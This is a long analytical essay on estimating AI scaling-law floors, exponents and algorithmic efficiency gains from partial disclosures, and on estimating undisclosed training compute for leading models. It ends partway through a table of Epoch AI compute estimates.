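An unknown compute unit u does not change the floor or the exponent. Readers can estimate the product K·u^(−g), but they cannot separate K from u. They can still measure the returns from each tenfold increase in compute, because a tenfold increase is the same in any unit, and they can check whether a new model falls short of the trend.

The loss chart in the GPT-4 report is of this kind, because OpenAI plotted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. The fitted curve was

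L(C) = a·C^b + c

This is the usual scaling law in different letters, where c is the floor and b is the exponent, including its minus sign. GPT-4's compute is set to 1, so a is the reducible loss the curve predicts for GPT-4. The curve was fitted only to models that used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and GPT-4's loss still matched the prediction.

Outsiders could therefore see no obvious shortfall up to GPT-4's scale without any FLOP figures. However, OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase, and prose might behave differently. It also published the formula without the fitted values, so readers have to estimate the floor and exponent from the plotted points, with the usual uncertainty.

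The report has a second chart, on the same scale, for the share of programming problems a model solves. OpenAI fitted a power law without a floor to the average negative logarithm of the pass rate, using models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. It registered these predictions before training finished, which makes them a stronger test than a curve drawn afterwards, and outsiders can appreciate this test without knowing the unit of compute.

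Readers can't tell from either chart whether training GPT-4 took 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP, so they can't say how much compute a given loss required or whether another company reached it with less. A FLOP figure for any one model on the chart would let them calculate the compute of all the others.

Conclusions that depend on the unit of compute can also mislead people who don't notice that they do. Ignatov tested several common rules for picking the model with the best trade-off between error and compute. Under one rule, a change of unit, such as from billions of operations to millions, changed the chosen model on 94 of 96 published curves.

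### A logarithmic axis without numbers

A chart may be less informative still, with a horizontal axis marked "log scale" and nothing else. Equal distances along the axis then multiply compute by equal factors, but readers do not know the factor. Call it s for each centimeter. If a model sits p centimeters from the left edge, where compute is C0, its compute is C0·s^p and its loss is

L = E + M·s^(−g·p), where M = K·C0^(−g)

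The data reveal s^(−g), the factor by which reducible loss shrinks with each centimeter. They do not reveal s and g separately.

If three models are spaced one centimeter apart on the chart and have losses of 2.100, 1.998 and 1.931, the reducible loss has to shrink by the same factor over each centimeter, which requires a floor of about 1.80. The reducible loss then falls by 34% per centimeter. The same chart fits an exponent of 0.18 if a centimeter means ten times the compute, 0.09 if it means a hundred times, and 0.36 if it means 3.2 times.

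The floor can still be inferred when the exponent cannot, because the floor is a height on the vertical axis and stretching the horizontal axis does not move it. Ignatov makes this precise by describing each curve with a number, calculated from its slope and curvature, that stays the same when a logarithmic axis is shifted or stretched. For a power law with a floor, that number is the reducible error divided by the floor, and the exponent drops out.

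The estimated floor is still very sensitive to noise. An error of 0.01 in the middle loss would change the estimate from 1.80 to 1.54 or 1.87, depending on the direction of the error. With more models, a reader could estimate the floor better, see whether returns per tenfold increase are shrinking, and check whether the newest model is above the curve. But the reader still could not tell how large those returns are.

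A strong assumption would give the compute axis a scale. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that changes to a model's architecture or data alter the coefficients of its scaling law but never the exponents. If so, loss falls as compute to the power of one-sixth, provided the developer splits compute optimally, and each centimeter in the example stands for about 12 times the compute. However, the paper presents this hypothesis as not yet fully verified, and the result depends heavily on the exponent. Exponents from 0.10 to 0.20, roughly the range of the published fits that include a floor, would make each centimeter stand for anywhere from 64 down to 8 times the compute. That range seems a fairer account of what a reader could know than the single figure of 12.

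### OpenAI's o1 chart

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced its first reasoning model, o1, includes a well-known chart whose compute axes are logarithmic but have no numbers. One panel plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for high school students, against the compute used in training. The other plots it against the compute the model used to think before answering. Accuracy rises steadily in both.

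In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argued that people were misreading charts like OpenAI's, which plot accuracy against compute on a logarithmic axis, as more impressive than they were. A straight line on such a chart means that compute must grow exponentially for accuracy to rise at a constant rate. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points of accuracy, but each additional point requires several percent more compute than the last, or far more, depending on the axis scale, which OpenAI left out.

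Ord also argued that brute force produces the same pattern. He compared o1's results with those of a study in which researchers ran a language model on the same problem up to thousands of times and kept the best answer. On several benchmarks, the success rate also rose in a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 did better than brute force, since otherwise it should not have taken so long to develop, but he thought OpenAI's chart provided little evidence for this.

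He would have been more impressed by a steeper line, or by one that leveled off at a higher score. Moving a line to the left only reduces the compute needed for a given score by a constant factor. To judge any of this, readers need to see a competing method on the same axis, tested over an overlapping range of compute, which a single curve without numbers doesn't provide.

The missing numbers were partly recoverable. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, November 2025) points out that the compute axes of both panels cover almost exactly a hundredfold range. Ord also found a later version of the chart with relative values that confirmed this. (Tick marks can reveal the scale of a logarithmic axis even without numbers, because they bunch together before each power of ten.) Ord could then treat compute as measured in an unknown unit and compare the slopes of the two panels.

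A hundredfold increase in thinking compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase, while a hundredfold increase in training compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate. It covers a 10,000-fold increase in training compute across o1 and its successor o3, over which accuracy on another version of the contest rose from about 26% to 88%.

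OpenAI's announcement also reports that o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when it gave its most common answer from 64 attempts. That is about 5 points per tenfold increase in attempts, far less than the 30 points from thinking longer. This only weakly supports Ord's guess that o1 beats brute force, because the voting started from 74%, where accuracy has less room to rise, and because voting is not the same as picking the best of many answers.

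Even a numbered axis can mislead a reader who doesn't know what kind of compute it measures. OpenAI's presenters did not explain the compute axis on the later chart. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that it probably shows only the compute used for reasoning training, not the much larger amount used for pretraining. The earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% on a difficult contest with 10,000 times less compute than o3, which would be unlikely if the axis showed total compute.

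The apparent returns depend heavily on whether the axis shows reinforcement learning compute or total training compute. Ord gives the example of a developer whose reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold. Total training compute then rises only from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute, an increase of about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in it makes the total 5.5 times as large. A straight line against reinforcement learning compute therefore becomes a curve against total compute. Switching from one to the other stretches the axis unevenly, so none of the quantities that a uniform stretch would leave unchanged can be relied on.

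The chart also doesn't show what happens outside the range it plots. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports data in which performance stops rising past a certain number of tokens in every release period examined, and a reader could not predict that plateau from a straight segment. The blog post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that logarithmic returns could still be worth paying for if there are thresholds. For example, a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. Its author is unsure whether such thresholds exist, and a chart of average accuracy cannot show whether they do.

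### Order and dates

If outsiders know only which models used more compute, they can fit nearly any decreasing curve to the published losses. They can choose a curve that spans those losses, then assign each model the compute that puts it on the curve. Because the fit is always perfect, they can't tell whether the reduction in loss from each tenfold increase in compute shrinks, stays constant or grows. Unless they assume a power law, they can't even infer that returns per FLOP fall.

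Two conclusions remain. The loss floor must be below the lowest loss anyone has reached on that text. If a model trained with more compute has a higher loss than one trained with less, the two cannot lie on the same falling curve, so something besides the amount of compute must have differed, such as the data or how the compute was split between model size and amount of data.

Dates can be more informative than order, but only with an extra assumption. Suppose effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms and data, grows by the same factor, G, every year. Then each year covers the same distance on a logarithmic compute axis, even if the axis has no numbers, and reducible loss is multiplied by G^(−g) annually. We can estimate g·log G from the data, but not g or G separately.

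Suppose reducible loss falls by a third every year. Epoch AI has estimated that training compute grows around fourfold a year. If nothing else had improved, the scaling exponent would be 0.29. But Epoch has also estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, which would make effective compute grow twelvefold and reduce the exponent to 0.16. Someone who attributed the whole improvement to additional compute would therefore estimate an exponent nearly twice the true one.

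A slowdown is ambiguous in the same way. If the growth of effective compute dropped from twelvefold to sixfold a year, the annual reduction in reducible loss would drop from 33% to 25%. On a chart against dates, the curve would appear to flatten even though the scaling law had not changed. If growth was irregular, equal periods on the date axis do not represent equal multiples of compute, and outsiders can infer little more than the order of the models by compute. Even that order may be uncertain, since a later model does not always come from a larger training run.

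Ord's discussion of o3 shows how misleading it can be to compare models by date when they use different amounts of compute to answer. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, scores rose from 32% to 88% within about three months. But the high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute per task as the low-compute version of o1. Ord estimated that better algorithms and cheaper hardware together reduce costs about fourfold a year, so it would take about five years to make up a factor of 1,000. By his reckoning, OpenAI had shown what would be affordable around 2030 rather than what three months of progress had achieved. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this benchmark, which makes the scores even harder to compare.

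### The break-even compute ratio

Outsiders often know something between these extremes, such as the compute ratio for one pair of models but not the next. Suppose a developer publishes losses of 2.30, 2.10 and 2.00 for three successive models, all measured on the same text. The second model used ten times as much compute as the first. The third used k times as much as the second, but outsiders don't know k.

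The loss fell by 0.20 and then by only 0.10, and it is tempting to say that returns have halved. But that depends on k. The newest model's returns per tenfold are

0.10 / log₁₀ k

Let k be the newest model's compute divided by that of the model before it. The newest model's return per tenfold increase in compute equals the earlier 0.20 when log₁₀ k is 0.5, or k is about 3.2. The return fell only if k was larger than that. If the newest model used twice as much compute as the one before it, the return rose to 0.33.

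A shortfall requires a larger ratio, because the scaling law already predicts that returns per tenfold will shrink. Assume a floor of 1.80. The reducible losses are then 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The earlier tenfold increase divided reducible loss by 0.50/0.30, or 1.67, which gives an exponent of

g = log₁₀ 1.67 = 0.222

The newest model divided reducible loss by a further 1.5. At the same exponent, that takes

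k = 1.5^(1/0.222) ≈ 6.2

The newest model falls short of the trend only if it used more than about 6.2 times the compute. If it used five times as much, the reduction in loss per tenfold increase in compute fell from 0.20 to 0.14, but the model still did slightly better than the loss of 2.01 that the trend predicted. A report of diminishing returns would then be true even though the model beat its scaling law. If it used ten times as much, the trend predicted a loss of 1.98, and the model's loss was 0.02 higher.

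The 3.2 does not depend on the floor, but the 6.2 does:

| Assumed floor | Exponent from the earlier tenfold | Compute ratio above which there is a shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 3.4 |
| 1.50 | 0.12 | 4.3 |
| 1.70 | 0.18 | 5.1 |
| 1.80 | 0.22 | 6.2 |
| 1.90 | 0.30 | 10 |
| 1.95 | 0.37 | 20 |

The break-even ratio grows without limit as the assumed floor approaches 2.00. A loss floor cannot be negative, so if the newest model used less than 3.4 times the compute, it beat the trend whatever the floor is. But outsiders could not show that it fell short of the trend, however much compute it used, unless they could also rule out a floor just below 2.00.

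Knowing k exactly would not remove this problem. If k were 10, all three models would fit perfectly on a curve with a floor of 1.90 and an exponent of 0.30. Any k above 3.4 allows an exact fit to the three losses, because the law has three adjustable numbers. Detecting a shortfall requires a fourth model or outside evidence about the floor or exponent.

Outside evidence helps quite a lot. If an analyst assumes that the exponent lies between 0.10 and 0.20, the earlier tenfold increase implies a floor between 1.33 and 1.76, and the break-even ratio lies between 4.0 and 5.6. A ratio above 5.6 indicates a shortfall, a ratio below 4.0 indicates none, and a ratio in between is inconclusive. This illustrates Manski's trade-off: the assumption makes the conclusion much sharper, but anyone who thinks this developer's exponent might be 0.25 has no reason to accept it.

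### Bounds on the exponent

Often the compute ratio is neither known nor completely unknown, because estimates of undisclosed compute come with ranges. It is then possible to calculate the corresponding range for the exponent. Take two models with losses L₁ and L₂, where the second has the lower loss and used k times the compute. Let R be the ratio of their reducible losses:

R = (L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E)

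Under the scaling law the coefficient cancels, leaving R = k^g. Taking logarithms gives

g = ln R / ln k

If k lies somewhere between k₁ and k₂, and k₁ is greater than 1, then

ln R / ln k₂ ≤ g ≤ ln R / ln k₁

The larger compute ratio gives the smaller exponent, since the same improvement took more compute.

For the models with losses of 2.10 and 2.00, R is 1.5, again assuming a floor of 1.80. If the newer model used between 3 and 30 times the compute, the exponent lies between 0.12 and 0.37. The earlier tenfold increase in compute had an exponent of 0.22, which is inside this range, so the data are consistent with a shortfall, an improvement or no change. Narrowing the compute estimate to between 8 and 20 times would put the exponent between 0.14 and 0.19, which would be a shortfall, provided the floor is 1.80.

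The upper bound on the exponent divided by the lower bound is always ln k₂ / ln k₁, whatever the losses are. The same relative uncertainty about compute therefore matters less when the models are further apart in compute. If one model used an estimated 3 to 30 times as much compute as the other, the exponent is uncertain by a factor of 3.1. An estimate of 30 to 300 times also spans a factor of ten, but the exponent is then uncertain by a factor of only 1.7. It therefore makes sense to apply these bounds to models several generations apart, although more is then likely to have changed between them. If outsiders cannot rule out that two models used the same compute, k₁ is 1 and there is no upper bound.

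The upper bound also disappears if the floor is unknown, even when the compute ratio is known exactly. The models with losses of 2.30 and 2.10 differ in compute by a factor of exactly ten. A floor of zero gives the lowest possible exponent, 0.04. As the floor approaches 2.10, the newer model's reducible loss approaches zero, so R and the exponent grow without limit. The two losses are consistent with a floor of 2.00, which implies an exponent of 0.48, a floor of 2.09, which implies 1.32, and a floor of 2.099, which implies 2.30.

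A later, better model rules out some combinations of floor and exponent. Once the developer reaches a loss of 2.00 on the same text, the floor must be below 2.00 and the exponent for the earlier pair of models must be below 0.48, provided all three models share one floor. This holds even if outsiders never learn how much compute the newest model used.

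## Why better algorithms and data look like returns to scale

The calculations so far assumed that a developer's models differ only in size, amount of training data and compute. But developers also change the network's design, the training method and the training text between flagship models. These changes lower the loss achievable with a given amount of compute, and an outsider who doesn't know about them will credit the improvement to scale.

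### Effective compute

Researchers usually express such an improvement as a compute multiplier. If a new training recipe reaches the same loss as the old one with a third of the compute, its multiplier is three. Effective compute is actual compute times the total multiplier since some reference date. People often call these gains algorithmic progress, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses "software progress" instead, because much of the gain may come from better data.

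With m for the multiplier, the scaling law becomes

L = E + K·(m·C)^(−g)

Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives

ln(L − E) = ln K − g·(ln C + ln m)

K is the same for every model in the series, so it drops out when we compare one year with the next:

yearly fall in ln(L − E) = g × (yearly growth in ln C + yearly growth in ln m)

Reducible loss falls at a rate equal to the scaling exponent times the sum of the growth rates of compute and efficiency. A chart of loss against dates shows only this product, not the exponent or either growth rate separately.

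Suppose the exponent is 0.18, compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows threefold. In natural logs, the two growth rates add up to 1.39 + 1.10 = 2.48. Multiplying by 0.18 gives a log decline of 0.447, so reducible loss falls 36% each year. The table shows which change in each of the three quantities could explain a slower or faster fall if the other two stayed the same.

| Yearly fall in reducible loss | Exponent | Or compute growth | Or efficiency growth |
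|---|---|---|---|
| 36% (starting point) | 0.18 | 4-fold | 3-fold |
| 25% | 0.12 | 1.6-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 45% | 0.24 | 9.2-fold | 6.9-fold |

Of the three explanations, only a change in the exponent is a change in returns to scale, but all three fit the same losses on the same dates.

Even if companies published the compute of every model, a fit to the flagship models' actual FLOP would still attribute the gains from better recipes to compute. In the example, that fit would give an exponent of 0.32. If the recipes then stopped improving while compute kept growing, the measured exponent would drop to 0.18, and new models would land above the old trend even though the scaling law for any fixed recipe had not changed. Hoffmann and colleagues avoided this problem by using one recipe throughout their experiments, but a company's successive releases use different recipes.

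### Estimates from published models

Outsiders can't observe the multiplier directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual way of estimating it to how economists measure productivity. Economists attribute to better methods any improvement that growth in the inputs doesn't explain.

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of test text. For 231 of these models they had the loss, publication date, size and amount of training data. They then fitted a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year:

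L = E + A/(p·N)^a + B/(q·D)^b

Here p and q are multipliers for parameters and data, and both grow exponentially with the date. The team compared about 90 variants by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. The preferred variant had no loss floor, because the team could not estimate one from the data.

By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year (1.8 to 6.3). The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a much wider 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a gain of 1.5-fold to 64-fold per year. The data stop in 2023, but people still use the result to describe the present, as *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) did in July.

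The wide interval leaves the exponent very uncertain. If reducible loss falls by 36% and compute grows fourfold each year, annual efficiency growth of 1.5-fold implies an exponent of 0.25, while 64-fold growth implies 0.08.

The central estimate is also uncertain. Compute and algorithms improved over the same years, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues also could not distinguish better data from better use of the same data. Extrapolating their trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000 times, but they observed no gain that large in their dataset. They warned that many innovations may help only at certain scales.

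Their formula also gives every developer the same efficiency in a given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can bias the result, because developers choose how much data to use after seeing how good their recipe is. If developers with better recipes also use more data, the regression attributes part of the recipe's benefit to the data and understates efficiency growth. If they use less data because a better recipe needs less, the regression overstates efficiency growth. In a simulation where efficiency truly grew by 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

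Whitfill suspects that the published rate of efficiency growth is too high. Controlled experiments give a data exponent of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' regression gives only about 0.04. Calculating the rate involves dividing by this exponent, so as a first guess the rate could be nine times too high. Ho and colleagues attribute the low exponent to the scale of the models in their dataset, and Whitfill accepts that the two kinds of study could differ for many other reasons.

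More recent estimates have not narrowed the range. Some researchers pick a level of performance and track the least training compute any model has used to reach it. With so few models, the resulting estimate can be badly wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute, which would imply a 244-million-fold (5^12) gain per year. Epoch AI found intervals from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year across the studies it reviewed. Anson Ho, who wrote the review and was first author of the 2024 paper, guesses about tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. His guess includes gains from training after pretraining, which pretraining loss does not reflect, so it shouldn't be used in the formula above.

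### Estimates from experiments

Experimenters can avoid the selection problem by choosing the recipes themselves. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and swapped its components one at a time for older or alternative ones. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. Going from an LSTM, the transformer's predecessor, to a modern transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at this scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

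The team then trained both types of network at a range of sizes. With the loss floor set at 1.9, the transformer's compute exponent was 0.093 and the LSTM's was 0.067. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale, from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one. Replacing the transformer's other components with older versions hardly changed the exponent.

A second gain that grows with scale came from replacing Kaplan and colleagues' split of compute between model size and data with Hoffmann and colleagues' split. Gundlach and colleagues' formula for this change gives a gain of 1.2 times at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 times at 10^24. When they extrapolate all the gains they studied to 2023 levels of compute, they account for a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, the new network and the new split together make up 88% of that total.

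The extrapolation is very long, because their largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the 2023 figure assumes more than 60,000 times the compute that 6ND gives for that model. If the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP is held fixed, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTMs, since researchers have spent far more effort learning to scale transformers. I trust the large totals less than the finding that the exponents differ.

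In September 2026, two researchers tested the effect of better data, which Gundlach and colleagues had not done. They paired each year's public model recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collection and trained the combinations from scratch. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, to the much larger and more carefully filtered UltraFineWeb. Since models trained on different text are hard to compare by loss, the researchers scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, the largest budget they tried, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

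Multiplying these two gains gives 44, but the researchers found that changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. An outsider who combines gains from separate papers this way will probably overestimate a developer's multiplier.

The experiment also provides little evidence about loss, because the scores come from benchmarks, and 10^19 FLOP is a tiny budget by current standards. The researchers could tune only a few settings, and they left out synthetic data and newly collected sources. They point out that many new model recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable, which is a benefit that a comparison of small models misses.

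*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model of fixed size to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The entries are unusually well documented, but because the model size is fixed, they too cannot show whether an improvement would help more or less in a larger model.

### Gains that change with scale

Most estimates treat an innovation as a constant multiplier, which moves the scaling curve sideways on a logarithmic compute axis without changing its exponent. The main analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, assumes that progress shifts the line between compute and capability but does not change its slope. This assumption is hard to test with historical data. When Ho and colleagues let the exponents change over time, the fit predicted held-out models almost as well as their preferred specification.

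Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the alternative with invented numbers. Suppose a mixture-of-experts design is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, at 10^20 FLOP, but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If the multiplier grows as a power of compute in between, then

m = m₀·C^h, with h = log₁₀(4/1.1)/5 = 0.11

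Putting this into the scaling law gives

L = E + K·m₀^(−g)·C^(−g(1+h))

The innovation has changed the exponent from 0.18 to 0.20, so each tenfold increase in compute now removes 37% of the reducible loss instead of 34%. Returns to scale really have improved, but only because the algorithm is better.

How much of an improvement came from scale and how much from algorithms then depends on the choice of reference scale. Suppose a developer moves from a dense model trained with 10^20 FLOP to a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^25. Measured against dense models, its effective compute has grown 400,000-fold, and there are two correct ways to divide that growth. If the new design's contribution is measured at the starting scale, it is a factor of 1.1, and scaling up contributes a factor of 364,000. If it is measured at the final scale, it is a factor of 4, and scaling up contributes a factor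 of 100,000.

Measured efficiency can grow without any new invention. A developer that adopted the design at 10^20 FLOP and then only bought more compute would see its advantage over dense models rise from 1.1 to 4. In a similar example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs but nothing relative to dense transformers.

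That example assumes mixture-of-experts models are always twice as efficient as dense ones, which is probably wrong. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models for *Towards Greater Leverage* and found that the advantage grew with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues from this and similar results that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated how much of past progress depended on scale.

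Other gains shrink as scale increases. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared training on 670 million tokens of raw web text with training on five filtered versions of it. Filtering helped at low compute, but with models of at least 330 million parameters and enough passes over the text, the unfiltered version gave the lowest loss. A filter like this makes the exponent smaller, because small models benefit from it more than large ones. The crossover may be far off for real developers. Mohri and colleagues project that it would take about 10^30 FLOP for a 240-trillion-token web collection. Still, their result suggests that the twelvefold gain from data at 10^19 FLOP may not carry over to the largest models.

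The ambiguity is smaller when two models are close together in compute. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and 3 × 10^25 the next. Matching the second model with the old recipe would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new recipe's multiplier is 3.3. At the first year's compute, the same recipe has a multiplier of 2.5. The two multipliers are much closer together than 1.1 and 4. Outsiders therefore face a tradeoff, because choosing models further apart in compute increases this ambiguity but makes uncertainty about compute affect the estimated exponent less.

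### Why model size alone misleads

Larger models have historically had lower losses, but knowing a model's size isn't enough to infer its loss, because developers can lower the loss without making the model larger, most simply by training it on more text. The table compares two hypothetical models using both the rounded constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, which Gundlach and colleagues also use, and Besiroglu and colleagues' refit.

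| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 30 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 9 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 300 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Loss, original constants | 1.937 | 1.898 |
| Loss, refit | 1.974 | 1.965 |

The smaller model has the lower loss under both sets of constants because it used 2.8 times the compute. An outsider who knew only the sizes might conclude that the developer had found a much better algorithm, or that larger models had stopped helping, even though both models used the same recipe.

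Knowing the compute as well would create the opposite problem. Under the refit, the best split of 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP gives a loss of 1.948, so the smaller model's loss is 0.017 above the curve. A well-split model would reach the same loss with half the compute. The choice of split accounts for all of this apparent shortfall.

Developers can also improve a small model through distillation, which means training it as a "student" to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". In an early example described by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. Researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher, which makes the student look very efficient. Including all of it would raise DistilBERT's total from about 3% of the teacher's compute to about 103%.

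*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that distillation can beat ordinary training for the same compute only up to a threshold that depends on the student's size, and that it saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. Given enough data or compute, ordinary training reaches a loss at least as low. Distillation is therefore more likely to distort comparisons involving a developer's small models than those involving its largest one.

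For a mixture-of-experts model, neither the total nor the active parameter count reliably predicts performance. Tian and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower training loss with less than a seventh of the compute. Putting its total size into the 6ND formula would overestimate its training compute about 20-fold. Using the active size would get the compute roughly right, but a curve fitted to dense models would then predict a much higher loss than the model reached.

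## Estimating undisclosed training compute

To separate the effect of scale from the effect of better recipes, we need a figure for training compute, C, which outsiders have to estimate for most leading models. They can count chips, multiply model size by data, work back from spending or electricity use, or build on a developer's remark about another model. A good estimate is accurate to within a factor of two or three. That is enough to rank models several generations apart but often too rough to show whether returns are falling, partly because random errors in compute make a scaling curve look flatter than it is.

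### Chips, speed, utilization and time

An outsider who knows what hardware a developer used, and for how long, can calculate

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds of training

Utilization is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve during training. They lose the rest to memory bottlenecks and network delays. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the group fills gaps in its database of models, puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30 to 50%. In one of its examples, OpenAI had disclosed that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work of one Nvidia V100 chip for 2,500 days. Epoch assumed a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and 30% utilization, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

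For a more recent training run, suppose a developer uses 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of an Nvidia H100. At 35% utilization for 90 days, the total is

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

If outsiders know only that utilization was between 25 and 50% and that training took between 60 and 120 days, the total could be anywhere from 1.3 × 10^26 to 5.2 × 10^26. If the errors in these two inputs are independent, both are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so a fairer range is about 1.6 × 10^26 to 4.2 × 10^26.

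A hardware-based estimate of training compute also depends on the number of chips and the number format, which outsiders may not know. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a wrong guess about the format doubles or halves the estimate. Outsiders also have little evidence about utilization, the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in training. When Epoch AI analyzed the growth of training compute, it had utilization estimates for only 22 models.

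### Size and data, spending, and remarks

If a developer publishes model size (N) and training tokens (D), the 6ND formula is better than an estimate from hardware and training time, because it needs no guess about utilization. For closed models, N and D come from leaks or guesses (some outsiders estimate N from a model's answers). The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* cites reports that GPT-4 had 280 billion active parameters and trained on 13 trillion tokens, which gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's estimate from hardware and training time is 2.1 × 10^25. Both calculations rely on unofficial reports that may share a source, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

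Training compute can also be estimated from spending. Dividing the cost of a training run by the hourly rental price of a chip gives chip-hours, which the hardware formula converts to FLOP. Anthropic has indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilization, $30 million buys about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI used the same statement to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

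Even if the cost of a training run were known exactly, the estimate of its compute would span a wide range. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and, for pretraining on a variant of the H100 with slower connections, utilization of 15 to 35%. Across those ranges, the compute a dollar buys varies 4.7-fold. Utilization in reinforcement learning is lower and even less certain, at 5 to 20% in the paper's main text and 1 to 10% in its appendix.

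Developers sometimes say how one model's compute compares with another's. Inflection, for example, said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Multiplying Epoch's GPT-4 estimate by 0.4 gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch raised this to 10^25 because an earlier and weaker Inflection model had used that much. The accuracy of the absolute figure depends on the GPT-4 estimate, but the ratio matters more for measuring returns. A developer comparing two of its own models can state that ratio exactly without revealing either total, which would be more useful than extensive work on chip counts.

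### Working backwards from benchmark scores

When all of these inputs are missing, Epoch estimates compute from performance. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute at which the curve matches the closed model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks.

Epoch tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the other models. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. One of the worst results was for DeepSeek-V2, which was estimated at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP but used 1.0 × 10^24. Epoch does not apply the method to reasoning models, which use extra compute when answering. It also avoids applying the method to models much newer than those on the curve, because better algorithms would make the estimates too high.

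Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores cannot be used to test for diminishing returns. If a developer used 10^26 FLOP to train a model that performed like one trained with 3 × 10^25, the method would estimate 3 × 10^25 and hide the shortfall. Epoch warns users to exclude such estimates from any analysis of how benchmarks relate to compute.

### Estimates for the leading closed models

The table gives Epoch AI's figures for twelve leading models released up to mid-2025. Several depend wholly or partly on benchmark scores.

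| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Main evidence | Epoch's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and duration | Low-precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Hardware and benchmarks | Low-precision |
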